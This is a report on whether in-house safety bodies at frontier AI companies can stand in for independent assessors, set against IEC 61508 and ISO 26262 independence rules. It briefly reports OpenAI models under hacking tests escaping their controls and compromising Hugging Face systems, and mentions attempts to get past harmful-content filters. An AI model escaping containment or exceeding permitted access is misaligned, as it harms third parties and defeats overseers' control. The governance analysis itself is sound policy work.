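# In-house safety oversight at frontier AI companies as a substitute for independent assessment

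## What is the question, and why does it arise for AI developers?

In-house safety oversight is the checking a company does on its own products through its staff, committees and board. In AI, it matters most at the frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use "frontier developer" only for organisations that design and train complete systems, which excludes the much larger number of firms that build products on another company's model.

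Frontier developers accept that the models they sell could, in the worst case, help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. Several have set up internal oversight bodies that are supposed to be separate from the people who build and sell the models. The question is whether such a body can do the job of an independent assessor in older hazardous industries such as nuclear power.

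A developer makes safety decisions at three points: whether to start or continue training a model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different safeguards at each point. During research, the company keeps a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Once staff start to use the model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to guard against misuse by customers. Harm can occur well before release. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill in 2026 got past the controls around them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

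### Safety frameworks, safety cases and self-assessment

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and on who decides. Most frameworks set capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science education make and use chemical or biological weapons, and others for models that might commit sabotage or automate AI research.

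It is less clear how tightly a framework binds the company that wrote it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The researchers also found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. The scores rate what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. These voluntary documents have nonetheless become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according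 to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough in a given setting. Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of following design rules and assuming that safety would result. The writer of a safety case must start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI model. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside testers.

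A safety case has to justify the thresholds in a developer's framework as well as show that the developer complies with it. A developer can keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model if it set the thresholds in the wrong place. Frontier AI developers are some way from meeting this standard. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate on safety cases for frontier AI nascent, and OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Under those guidelines, however, OpenAI should require structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

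Buhl and colleagues describe three steps in using a safety case: the developer writes it, someone reviews it, and decision-makers receive it. They say the reviewer is typically an independent third party but can be internal. If the reviewer and the decision-makers are both within the company, it is assessing itself, because its own people gather the evidence, judge whether it is good enough and act on that judgement.

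Frontier developers mostly work this way, with or without a formal safety case. At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and one designated officer normally make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a staff group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which company leadership can approve or reject.

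In a recent example, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and announced the result. The result went against its short-term interest, since it had paused work on the model, so self-assessment can produce answers that are unwelcome to the company.

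In-house oversight can also reach wrong conclusions. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that no monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, saying that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may well be true, but the company under assessment was still free to change the standard in the middle of an assessment.

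Outsiders have some role in this oversight. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with frontier AI laws, the company "may" seek input from outside experts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company to evaluate its models and safeguards. Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it judged the risks correctly.

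Self-assessment is a concern because a developer that finds its own model too dangerous loses time and revenue, and a competitor may overtake it. Anthropic openly cites this pressure. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. Its current policy does not, because the company argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI likewise allows itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and finds that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Both positions are defensible, but they leave the developer to judge when competition justifies accepting more risk.

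### Assessing, deciding and governing

People arguing about in-house oversight bodies often treat three jobs as one. Assessing means finding out whether a safety claim is true. Deciding means approving or stopping a step. Governing means choosing the people who decide, and removing them if necessary.

Assessing a model, deciding whether to release it and overseeing that decision can be quite separate jobs, as an invented example shows. A developer called Larkfield plans to release a model on 1 March. The model can provide a good deal of dangerous biological information, and Larkfield's framework allows the release of such a model only if the filters that block harmful answers are "robust". Testers working for the company's safety group spend a week trying to get past the filters and succeed in 9 of 300 attempts. The group concludes that the filters are not robust and recommends a month's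 delay. The chief executive reads the report, decides that closer monitoring of customer accounts will cover the gap, and releases the model on time. The board hears about it on 10 March. It could dismiss the chief executive, but it has no view of its own on whether 9 in 300 is a lot, and it does nothing.

The safety group only made an assessment, and the chief executive made the decision. The board governs and has the most power of the three on paper, but that power made no difference to the release.

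If Larkfield gives the safety group a veto, the group can decide as well as assess. But if the chief executive appoints its head and sets its budget, the group answers to the person it may have to stop. If Larkfield instead pays an outside laboratory to repeat the tests, it gets a more independent assessment, but the laboratory can't stop the release, just as the safety group couldn't without a veto. If a trust appoints the board, the trustees govern only indirectly, and they still depend on those 300 attempts to know whether the model is safe. Under all these arrangements, the standard is still the word "robust", which Larkfield's management chose.

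The real bodies are spread across the three jobs in much the same way:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the member of staff who sees that the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, and who approves major model decisions together with the chief executive.
- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a group of internal safety leaders who review the evidence on a model and advise management.
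- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body with no financial stake in the company that elects a majority of its board.
- OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board that oversees safety decisions and can halt a release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) mainly assesses, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decides, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) mainly governs. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has some power to decide but is not part of management. Calling any of them "independent" is not very informative without specifying what it does and whom it is independent from.

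### The two rival claims

One side holds that enough separation inside a company produces independent judgement, from people with better access than any outsider would get. This view has considerable merit. Insiders know how a model was trained and which tests it has already seen. They can also work at the speed of development: OpenAI reached its first conclusion on Astra within days of the test results. Even advocates of outside audits agree that much of the relevant detail is legitimately secret. Outside assessment is also not yet a mature profession. Anthropic plans to seek outside reviews of its Risk Reports, but calls the effort an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. In the meantime, it promises to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. The functional safety standards, which govern the design of protective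 equipment in factories and cars, also accept assessors from inside the company for some of the work.

The other side holds that no body the developer creates can vouch for the developer to outsiders, even if nobody lies. The developer wrote the body's charter, pays its members or chose the first of them, and controls most of what the public learns about its work, so an outsider who sees only the published result can't tell an honest body from a compliant one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They also challenge the premise about access, arguing that safety auditors could see a company's secrets under strict terms, as financial auditors and prospective buyers routinely do.

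Developers concede part of this. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and to support independent assessments. Both companies now rely on internal bodies, but neither treats them as the final answer.

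Part of the disagreement goes away once it is clear who needs the assurance. A chief executive who wants to avoid a catastrophe needs good advice, and a well-placed insider may give better advice than a visitor. A government, an insurer or a member of the public needs a reason to believe the company, and an excellent internal body that nobody can inspect gives them little more reason than a poor one. People still disagree about whether an in-house body can stay independent when a "no" would be expensive for the company. If it can't, the company loses the good advice too. Outside assessment has the same weakness in a milder form. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential information.

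The report begins its evidence with functional safety standards, because engineers have already had to settle how independent a checker must be for a given degree of danger. Their answers lead to six questions, including who manages the checker, who can remove the checker, and who writes the criteria. The report applies these questions to the officers and advisory groups inside management, then to Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee. It then covers what in-house checks have stopped and missed, why safety staff have left, and what happened in other industries that let companies check themselves. The last body of evidence is the work that outside assessors now do, because any verdict on in-house oversight has to compare it with that alternative.

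## What do functional safety standards demand of the people who check safety?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system or its protective devices working correctly when needed. For example, a chemical reactor may have a sensor that detects high pressure and a controller that then closes the feed valve. If the controller fails, the reactor can burst even if the operators make no mistakes. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for such systems, and committees have adapted it for particular industries. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the version for road vehicles.

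Engineers wrote IEC 61508 because of the use of software in safety systems. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recounts how plants ran their emergency shutdowns on simple electrical relays until industrial programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many engineers distrusted the controllers because they could understand and check a relay circuit fairly easily, but a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until some unusual condition triggered it. There was also no widely accepted way to build safety-critical software. The industry responded with IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), the first edition of IEC 61508. It lets companies use software in safety systems on certain conditions, including that someone sufficiently independent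 assesses the result.

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the third, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, a British industry group that helps revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected date. The new edition adds an annex on how independent various checkers must be. For cars, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is in force. In January 2024, UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a successor in 2027. That now looks early, since the first part was still a working draft in March 2026.

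### Four kinds of check

Functional safety engineers distinguish four kinds of check, and people in the field often confuse the last two:

- Verification happens after each stage of the work. Someone confirms that the output meets the requirements for that stage, for example that the controller's program matches its design document.
- Validation happens when the system is complete. Engineers show that it meets its safety requirements, perhaps by simulating high pressure and timing the valve.
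- In an audit, an independent examiner finds out whether staff follow the safety procedures and whether those procedures suit their purpose.
- In a functional safety assessment, someone investigates the evidence and judges whether the system has achieved functional safety.

An assessment is the broadest of these. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), assessors use the results of audits, but they also ask whether the safety requirements are complete, consistent and sufficient. Suppose the requirements for the reactor call for the valve to close within ten seconds, and it closes in nine. The system passes validation, but it is still dangerous if the reactor can burst in six seconds, and it is the assessor's job to notice. The association reports that errors in specification, of which this is an example, have caused almost half of serious hazardous incidents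 in the past.

In these terms, Anthropic's yearly third-party review of how it follows its procedures is closer to an audit than an assessment.

### What an assessor does under IEC 61508

Clause 8 of the standard's first part sets out the rules for assessment. In IEC (1997), the final draft of the first edition, the company appoints one or more people to carry out the assessment. They must have access to everyone who worked on any stage, and to all relevant information, hardware and software. They consider every phase from the first concept to decommissioning. They should also assess the designers' tools, such as compilers, since a faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program.

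The company can schedule assessments after each phase or after several, but one must take place before the hazards are present. Lundteigen notes that in the process industry the assessment just before start-up is mandatory, while earlier ones, on the requirements and the design, are optional but often recommended. The 61508 Association warns against leaving everything to the end because the assessors have the same amount of work, but their findings come too late to prevent wasted effort.

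The assessors and the managers responsible for functional safety must both approve the assessment plan, so neither side can narrow the scope alone. The plan also sets the resources and the independence and competence of the assessors. The assessors then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, but clause 8 gives them no veto over whether the plant starts up. However, the next assessment must cover earlier recommendations and how far the company has acted on them, so a company that overrides a rejection will have to account for it.

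According to Lundteigen, an assessment can take one or two people a few days of preparation, followed by one or two days of visits and interviews in which they spot-check the main documents. The job can be this small because the company has been producing evidence in a prescribed form throughout the project. Without those records, an assessor would have to do much more work or would learn much less.

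Assessors must also be competent, and IEC says the competence they need depends on the novelty of the design and the consequences of failure. The 61508 Association adds that the most serious failings tend to be in areas that the project team never addressed. A checklist is not much help in finding those, so the association wants the person accountable for the assessment to have expert knowledge and be able to think beyond the rules.

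### How independent the assessor must be

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines three levels of independence:

- An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An independent department is separate and distinct from the departments responsible for those activities.
- An independent organisation is separate and distinct, by management and other resources, from the organisations responsible for them.

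An independent person can sit next to the designer and report to the same manager. An independent organisation must have separate management and resources, but its definition does not mention ownership.

The standard sets the minimum level in two tables. One covers the phases before and after the safety system is built, including hazard analysis, installation, operation and modification. There, the minimum depends on the consequences of the system failing when needed. The other covers the system's design and construction, including its software. There, the minimum depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 for how much risk reduction a safety function must deliver. For a function that acts only in an emergency, SIL 1 means that it fails less than once in 10 demands, and SIL 3 less than once in 1,000.

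The two tables have the same entries, so a single grid can show both:

| Who assesses | Consequence A (minor injury), or SIL 1 | Consequence B (one death, or serious permanent injury), or SIL 2 | Consequence C (several deaths), or SIL 3 | Consequence D (very many deaths), or SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | X | X1 | Y | Y |
| Independent department | – | X2 | X1 | Y |
| Independent organisation | – | – | X2 | X |

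X marks the minimum level and Y marks a level that is insufficient. A dash means no recommendation either way. X1 and X2 are alternatives, and only one of them applies to a given project. Take the column for SIL 3. If X1 applies, an independent department is enough. If X2 applies, the department no longer qualifies and the company needs an independent organisation. (The 1997 draft has "HR", for highly recommended, where the current edition has X, and "NR", for not recommended, where it has Y.)

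IEC lists five factors that favour X2 over X1:

- lack of experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- greater novelty of the design
- greater novelty of the technology
- less standardisation of the design's features

Unless a standard for its industry specifies X1 or X2, the company should write down why it chose one over the other. If a system carries out several safety functions, the highest SIL among them determines the level for them all.

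The 1997 draft let a company use a less independent assessor than the table called for, provided it recorded its reasons. This is a loophole, but a regulator would probably want to read those reasons after an accident.

Clause 8 does not explain why more serious hazards require more independent assessors. The reason is probably that people who work together share assumptions as well as a boss. Someone from the same team may miss the same problem, or may see it but find it awkward to press the point. A company can accept that risk when a failure would lead only to a few days of sick leave.

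### When a company's own people count as an independent organisation

SIL 4 requires assessment by an independent organisation. This does not clearly rule out in-house assessment, because of a note that IEC attached to clause 8.2.12 of the first edition.

Under the note, some companies may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person or department, because they are too small or lack the expertise. Other companies "may be able to use their own resources" to meet the requirement for an independent organisation. To do so, they need an internal organisation that is skilled in risk assessment and in applying safety-related systems. It must be independent of the people responsible for the main development, and separate from them in its management and other resources.

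IEC has also used this text to answer whether a high level of independence means that a company needs a third-party certificate. IEC says that it depends on the company's organisation and expertise, then gives the note. The automation company Omron reproduces this answer on its help page *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*.

People who favour in-house oversight can rely on this passage. It is a note, and notes in IEC standards explain requirements rather than create them, but it fits the definition, which requires separate management and resources and sets no condition on who owns the organisation. It also applies at the top of the scale, so IEC accepts that the right assessor for a safety system whose failure could kill very many people may work for the same company. This is sensible where a large engineering firm has a central safety group with more relevant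 experience than any consultancy it could hire.

The conditions are demanding, though, and a group must meet all of them. A highly skilled group still fails if it depends on the development side for its budget, as does a group with a fully separate budget whose members can't judge the evidence. Clause 8 also doesn't specify who must confirm that the conditions are met. The company makes that judgement first, and a certifier, customer or regulator may challenge it later.

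The note also doesn't specify how far up the company the separation has to go, and neither does I3, the equivalent level in the car standard. All reporting lines in a company eventually meet. In a hypothetical conglomerate that makes paint, pumps and turbine controls, the central safety group reports to a technical director at headquarters, while the turbine division has its own head and its own profit target. The two lines meet at the chief executive, who has dozens of other products to think about and no particular interest in when one controller goes on sale, so it is reasonable to call the safety group separate.

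At a company whose whole business is a single series of AI models, the chief executive sets the launch date, raises money based on that date and makes the final decision on release. A safety group that reports to this chief executive reports to the person responsible for the main development, even if no research manager has any power over the group. On the most natural reading of the note, the reporting lines for safety and development would have to meet higher up, at the board or whoever appoints it. Even that would help only if the board members were themselves at some distance from the development.

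For AI, "other resources" also include computing power and access to the model, which testers need and the research and product teams want too. If the head of research decides how much the testers get, they depend on the development side for what they most need, even if someone else pays their salaries.

### Independence in the car industry

ISO 26262 grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The manufacturer sets the level by rating how severe the injuries could be, how often people are in situations where the hazard matters, and how well a driver could control it. ASIL D is for the worst combination, such as a potentially fatal failure in everyday driving that the driver can do little to control.

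The standard's second part sets out three "confirmation measures". 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article on electronic parking brakes from a Chinese automotive website, explains how they fit together. In confirmation reviews, someone checks the project's key documents, including the hazard analysis, the safety concept and the safety case, against the standard's requirements. In a functional safety audit, someone checks the processes. The functional safety assessment is the measure mainly concerned with whether the design is good, and it uses the results of the reviews and audits to consider whether the safety measures are suitable and effective. Teams should plan the assessment before system-level development starts, carry it out step by step, and finish it before the product's release for production.

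Four levels set how independent the person who does the checking must be:

- At I0, the measure is advisable but optional. If the company does carry it out, a different person from the author of the work must do it.
- At I1, a different person must carry it out.
- At I2, it must be someone from outside the team, who doesn't report to the same direct superior.
- At I3, it must be someone who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. Release authority is the power to decide that a product goes out.

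For the functional safety assessment, the 2018 edition specifies no requirement at ASIL A, I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. For the confirmation review of the hazard analysis, it calls for I3 whatever the rating, because the hazard analysis produces the rating. If a team could rate its own hazard as minor without an independent review, it could escape most of the later checks.

The car standard, ISO 26262, is more lenient than IEC 61508 in one way, since another department of the same company can reach I3 without a special note. It is stricter, or at least more explicit, in another way, because it adds release authority to the management and resources that IEC 61508 mentions. A reviewer with a separate boss and budget can still be in a weak position if the department under review can release the product regardless of the reviewer's opinion.

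### Two worked examples

Morven Chemicals, an invented company, is building a reactor. Its automation department designs a shutdown function that closes the feed valve when the pressure passes a limit, and the risk analysis puts the function at SIL 3.

Neither the engineer who programmed the controller nor her colleague in the automation department, who spent the year working on another plant, can assess the function. The colleague is an independent person, but SIL 3 requires more than that. Morven's process safety department has its own head and took no part in the design, so it could do the assessment if X1 applies. Morven would have a decent case for X1 if it had already installed the same controller, with much the same program, on a dozen similar reactors.

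If the reactor uses a new chemical process and the team has written new software for it, X2 applies and the process safety department no longer qualifies. Morven could then hire an assessment firm. It couldn't use the consultancy that helped write the safety requirements, because that consultancy, though outside the company, would be judging its own work. Under IEC's note, Morven could also use its parent group's central safety unit, as long as that unit has its own management and budget and enough engineers who know such systems.

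All of this applies to the design and construction of the shutdown function. For the hazard analysis, Morven has to use the consequence table. If a burst reactor could kill several people on the shift, the assessor must again be either an independent department or an independent organisation. If the gas could reach a nearby town and kill very many people, the assessor must be an independent organisation, even though the shutdown function is only SIL 3. The SIL can be lower than the consequences suggest because a relief valve and other protections also reduce the risk, so each needs a lower SIL than it would alone.

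In the second example, a car maker's brake department develops electronic brakes. The hazard is that software applies the brakes hard at motorway speed without the driver's command. The department rates this ASIL D, and an I3 reviewer confirms the rating. The functional safety assessment also has to be at I3:

| Candidate | Could they assess it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague on the brake software team | No | Has the same direct superior as the authors, so reaches only I1 |
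| An engineer from another team in the brake department | No | Has a different direct superior, which is enough for I2, but belongs to the same department |
| A safety specialist at headquarters whose post the brake department pays for | No | Depends on the brake department for resources |
| A safety manager who answers to the head of brakes, who approves the product for production | No | Is under both the management and the release authority of that department |
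| The company's functional safety department, with its own head and budget and no ties to the brake department's approval | Yes | Meets all three conditions of I3 |
| An outside assessment firm that took no part in the design | Yes | Meets I3, though it is worth asking who chose and pays it |

The last row shows that using an outside firm does not remove every conflict of interest. If the head of brakes picks the firm, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again, the firm has a reason to please the brake department, though perhaps a weaker one than an employee has.

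### What would a frontier model call for?

There is no SIL or ASIL for a frontier model, and the new edition of IEC 61508 won't provide one. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a notice of the draft from BSI, the British national standards body, sorts AI software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I software with existing functional safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods, which a companion specification provides. Adequate methods don't yet exist for Class III. The draft applies to Classes I and II, but for Class III it applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. A frontier model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than a written specification, almost certainly belongs in Class III, so only the chips it runs on could have a SIL.

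A company can use the consequence table without a SIL, because it only has to say how bad the result would be if the safety measures failed when needed. Frontier developers have largely done so already, since their frameworks address harms such as biological weapons. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch concerns events that kill at least 1,000 people, which on any sensible reading is "very many people killed", or consequence D. At that level the minimum is an independent organisation, and an independent department is not enough.

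The required level of independence would probably be the same even if consequence D is too pessimistic for today's models and C, for several deaths, fits better, because the factors that favour X2 would apply. Frontier models are highly complex, their design and technology are new, and there is little standardisation. Developers could argue only that they have experience with similar designs, since each model resembles the one before it, but new abilities have still surprised the companies that trained them.

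There are serious objections to reading the table in this way.

IEC 61508 is about safety functions, and a frontier model isn't one. In the reactor example, the model would correspond to the reactor, which creates the hazard, and not to the valve that controls it. Developers do surround their models with protective measures, such as filters that block dangerous answers, monitors that watch for misuse, and sandboxes. One could define a safety function for a filter, for example that the system withholds instructions for making a listed pathogen when a customer asks for them. But developers haven't done this in the way that IEC 61508 would need, so the SIL table can't be applied. The table for hazard analysis still can, because that analysis comes before anyone has defined a safety function, and its counterpart in AI is the work of finding out what the model can do and who could be harmed.

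No agreed failure rate exists either. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 did not let anyone claim that a single emergency system would fail less than once in 100,000 demands. Nobody can measure a rate anywhere near that low for a model's safeguards. Testers got past the filters of Larkfield, the invented developer, in 9 of 300 attempts, a failure rate of 3%. That rate would correspond to SIL 1 for a hazard such as a pressure surge, but an attacker can try again with different wording. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would get through at least once with a probability of about 95%. Apart from requirements at the hazard analysis stage, IEC 61508 leaves deliberate attacks to separate security standards.

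Independence matters more when safety is hard to measure, because the decision then depends more on the judgement of the people making it. IEC 61508 already deals with failures that nobody can express as a rate, such as errors in the specification or the software. Lundteigen calls these systematic faults, and the standard limits them through disciplined methods and by having people check the work.

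A further objection is that models change. Developers update a model after release, connect it to new tools and alter its instructions, and the same model can behave differently in different settings. An assessment of a model may therefore be out of date in weeks, whereas an assessment of a valve stays valid until someone modifies the plant. IEC 61508 calls for analysing each modification and assessing the system again during operation, and Lundteigen gives five years as an example of the interval for a plant. Outside assessors who visit occasionally could not keep up with AI development, which gives an advantage to insiders, or to outsiders who work inside the company.

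IEC also requires an assessment before the hazards are present, which for most products means before they go into service. But a frontier model can be dangerous while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI models, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. If the rule applied to frontier models, an assessment just before release would come too late.

There is also the practical objection that few people are both independent and competent. Under the table, novelty is a reason to require an independent organisation, but it also raises the level of competence that an assessor needs, and much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them. IEC's note might seem to be written for this situation. A frontier developer could argue that its internal organisation meets the table's requirement because it has the necessary skill and separate management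 and resources, and nothing in the text rules that out.

The table supports the claim that if a hazard could kill very many people, engineers in this tradition would not accept an assessment from a separate person or an ordinary separate department, and would want written reasons from a company that settled for one. An in-house body would have to show that it meets the note's conditions. The table does not show that a frontier developer must use an outside assessor, or that any particular model is unsafe. IEC 61508 doesn't apply to frontier models, so developers break no rule if their in-house bodies fall short. But those bodies would then be less independent than engineers ask for with reactors, a much better understood technology.

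### Six tests of separation

The two standards' rules lead to six questions to ask of any body that checks safety, inside or outside the company. Four are based on the standards' text, and two are inferences from how functional safety works.

| Test | Question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Management line | Does the body report to someone who isn't responsible for developing the product? | Text: the IEC definition of an independent organisation and its note; ISO's I2 and I3 |
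| Resources | Does the body control enough money, staff and equipment without depending on the developers? | Text: the IEC definition and note; ISO's I3 |
| Release authority | Is the body independent of whoever decides that the product goes out? | Text: ISO's I3 |
| Protection from removal | Can the people it checks dismiss its members, or dissolve it? | Inference |
| Access and competence | Can the body see all the evidence, and can it judge what it sees? | Text: IEC clause 8 and its annex on competence |
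| Criteria | Does someone outside the company write the standard that the body applies? | Inference |

The test of release authority is easy to confuse with a test for veto power. The ISO wording concerns who the assessor answers to, and neither standard gives the assessor the final decision. Under IEC's rules, the assessor recommends and someone else decides. A body can pass the test without a veto, or fail it with one, depending on whether it answers to the person whose decision it is checking. A veto helps a checker who is otherwise secure, but a body that shares in a decision may later find it hard to judge that decision impartially.

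The requirement for separate management fairly directly implies protection from removal. A safety group may have its own head and budget, but if the chief executive can replace that head at will, the separation lasts only as long as the chief executive likes the group's conclusions. The standards don't spell this out, and may not need to in industries where a regulator, insurer or customer would ask why the assessor had been changed halfway through a project. Frontier developers have fewer outsiders in a position to ask, so the group's own rules have to provide that protection.

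The test on criteria has the least support in the text but is arguably the most important. Clause 8 doesn't require the criteria to come from outside the company, because the standard itself supplies them from outside. National committees send experts to draft IEC 61508 and then vote on it. A manufacturer can't redefine SIL 3 as one failure in 50 demands, or decide that an independent department is independent enough to assess a SIL 4 system. The assessor can therefore disagree with the company about the system while both accept the same criteria.

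Lundteigen notes that authorities, companies or society may set the criteria for acceptable risk, depending on the sector. A plant owner can sometimes choose how much risk to tolerate, within the law, but does not control how that choice is converted into a safety integrity level (SIL) or what evidence a SIL requires. A frontier developer sets the threshold, decides what evidence counts and defines words such as "robust". Even an otherwise fully independent assessor would therefore be checking the company against its own promises.

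The tests can be applied to Larkfield, where the safety group found the weak filters and the chief executive released the model anyway. The group passes the tests for access and competence, since it ran the 300 attempts and understood what they meant. It fails four others because it reports to the chief executive, who sets its budget, decides on releases and can replace its head. It also fails on criteria, because Larkfield's management chose the word "robust". If Larkfield paid an outside laboratory to repeat the work, the laboratory would do better on the management line and release authority, but no better on criteria. It would have its own staff, but Larkfield could decline to renew its contract and might give it only limited access to the model.

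## How separate are the safety officers and advisory groups inside management?

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more power than the safety group at Larkfield, because the RSO takes part in the final decision on a model. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic put into effect in July 2026, the RSO is a member of staff with these main duties:

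- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking major contracts against the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receiving reports of possible breaches and dealing with them
- interpreting the policy where its meaning is unclear
- proposing changes to it

Some of these duties conflict. An RSO who has approved a release may later receive a complaint that it broke the policy, and would then be judging their own decision by their own interpretation of that policy.

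On paper, the RSO can probably stop a release. The chief executive and the RSO decide together whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead, which most naturally means that both must agree. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and no rule on who appoints the RSO, who can remove the RSO or whom the RSO reports to. Since the RSO is a member of staff, the answer to all three is most likely the chief executive, who could then settle a disagreement by appointing someone else.

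The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the case depends heavily on that argument. Presumably the chief executive and the RSO decide that too.

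The RSO's other job also affects independence. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role when Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. A chief science officer shares responsibility for the research behind the models, so he would be approving work from his own part of the company. A co-founder also normally owns a lot of the company's stock, and could not meet the stricter rule Anthropic sets for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, which bars them and anyone above them in their organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there.

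One advantage of giving the job to a founder, though, is that a founder would find it easier to get busy teams to cooperate, where a junior compliance officer might struggle. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, advised on the policy and reported to the RSO, describes the work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One of the policy's goals was to build filters that users couldn't easily get around to obtain help with chemical or biological weapons. This took much more than research, because engineers had to fit the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. The RSO took part in many of these decisions and met regularly with people from different departments. Karnofsky believes that the filters are more robust than they would have been without something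 like the policy.

Anthropic has improved the way staff can report suspected breaches. In the May 2025 version of the policy, it promised a process for notifying the RSO anonymously. Staff can now choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect people who report from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it can decide whether to tell the public.

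ISO 26262's levels of independence apply to people who check work rather than approve it, so they fit the RSO only loosely. An RSO who is also chief science officer resembles I1, because that person did not write the risk assessment but is not from outside the work. An RSO who had no other post and reported directly to the chief executive might reach I2. Neither could reach I3, which requires independence from the responsible department in release authority, because the RSO shares that authority with the chief executive.

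### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

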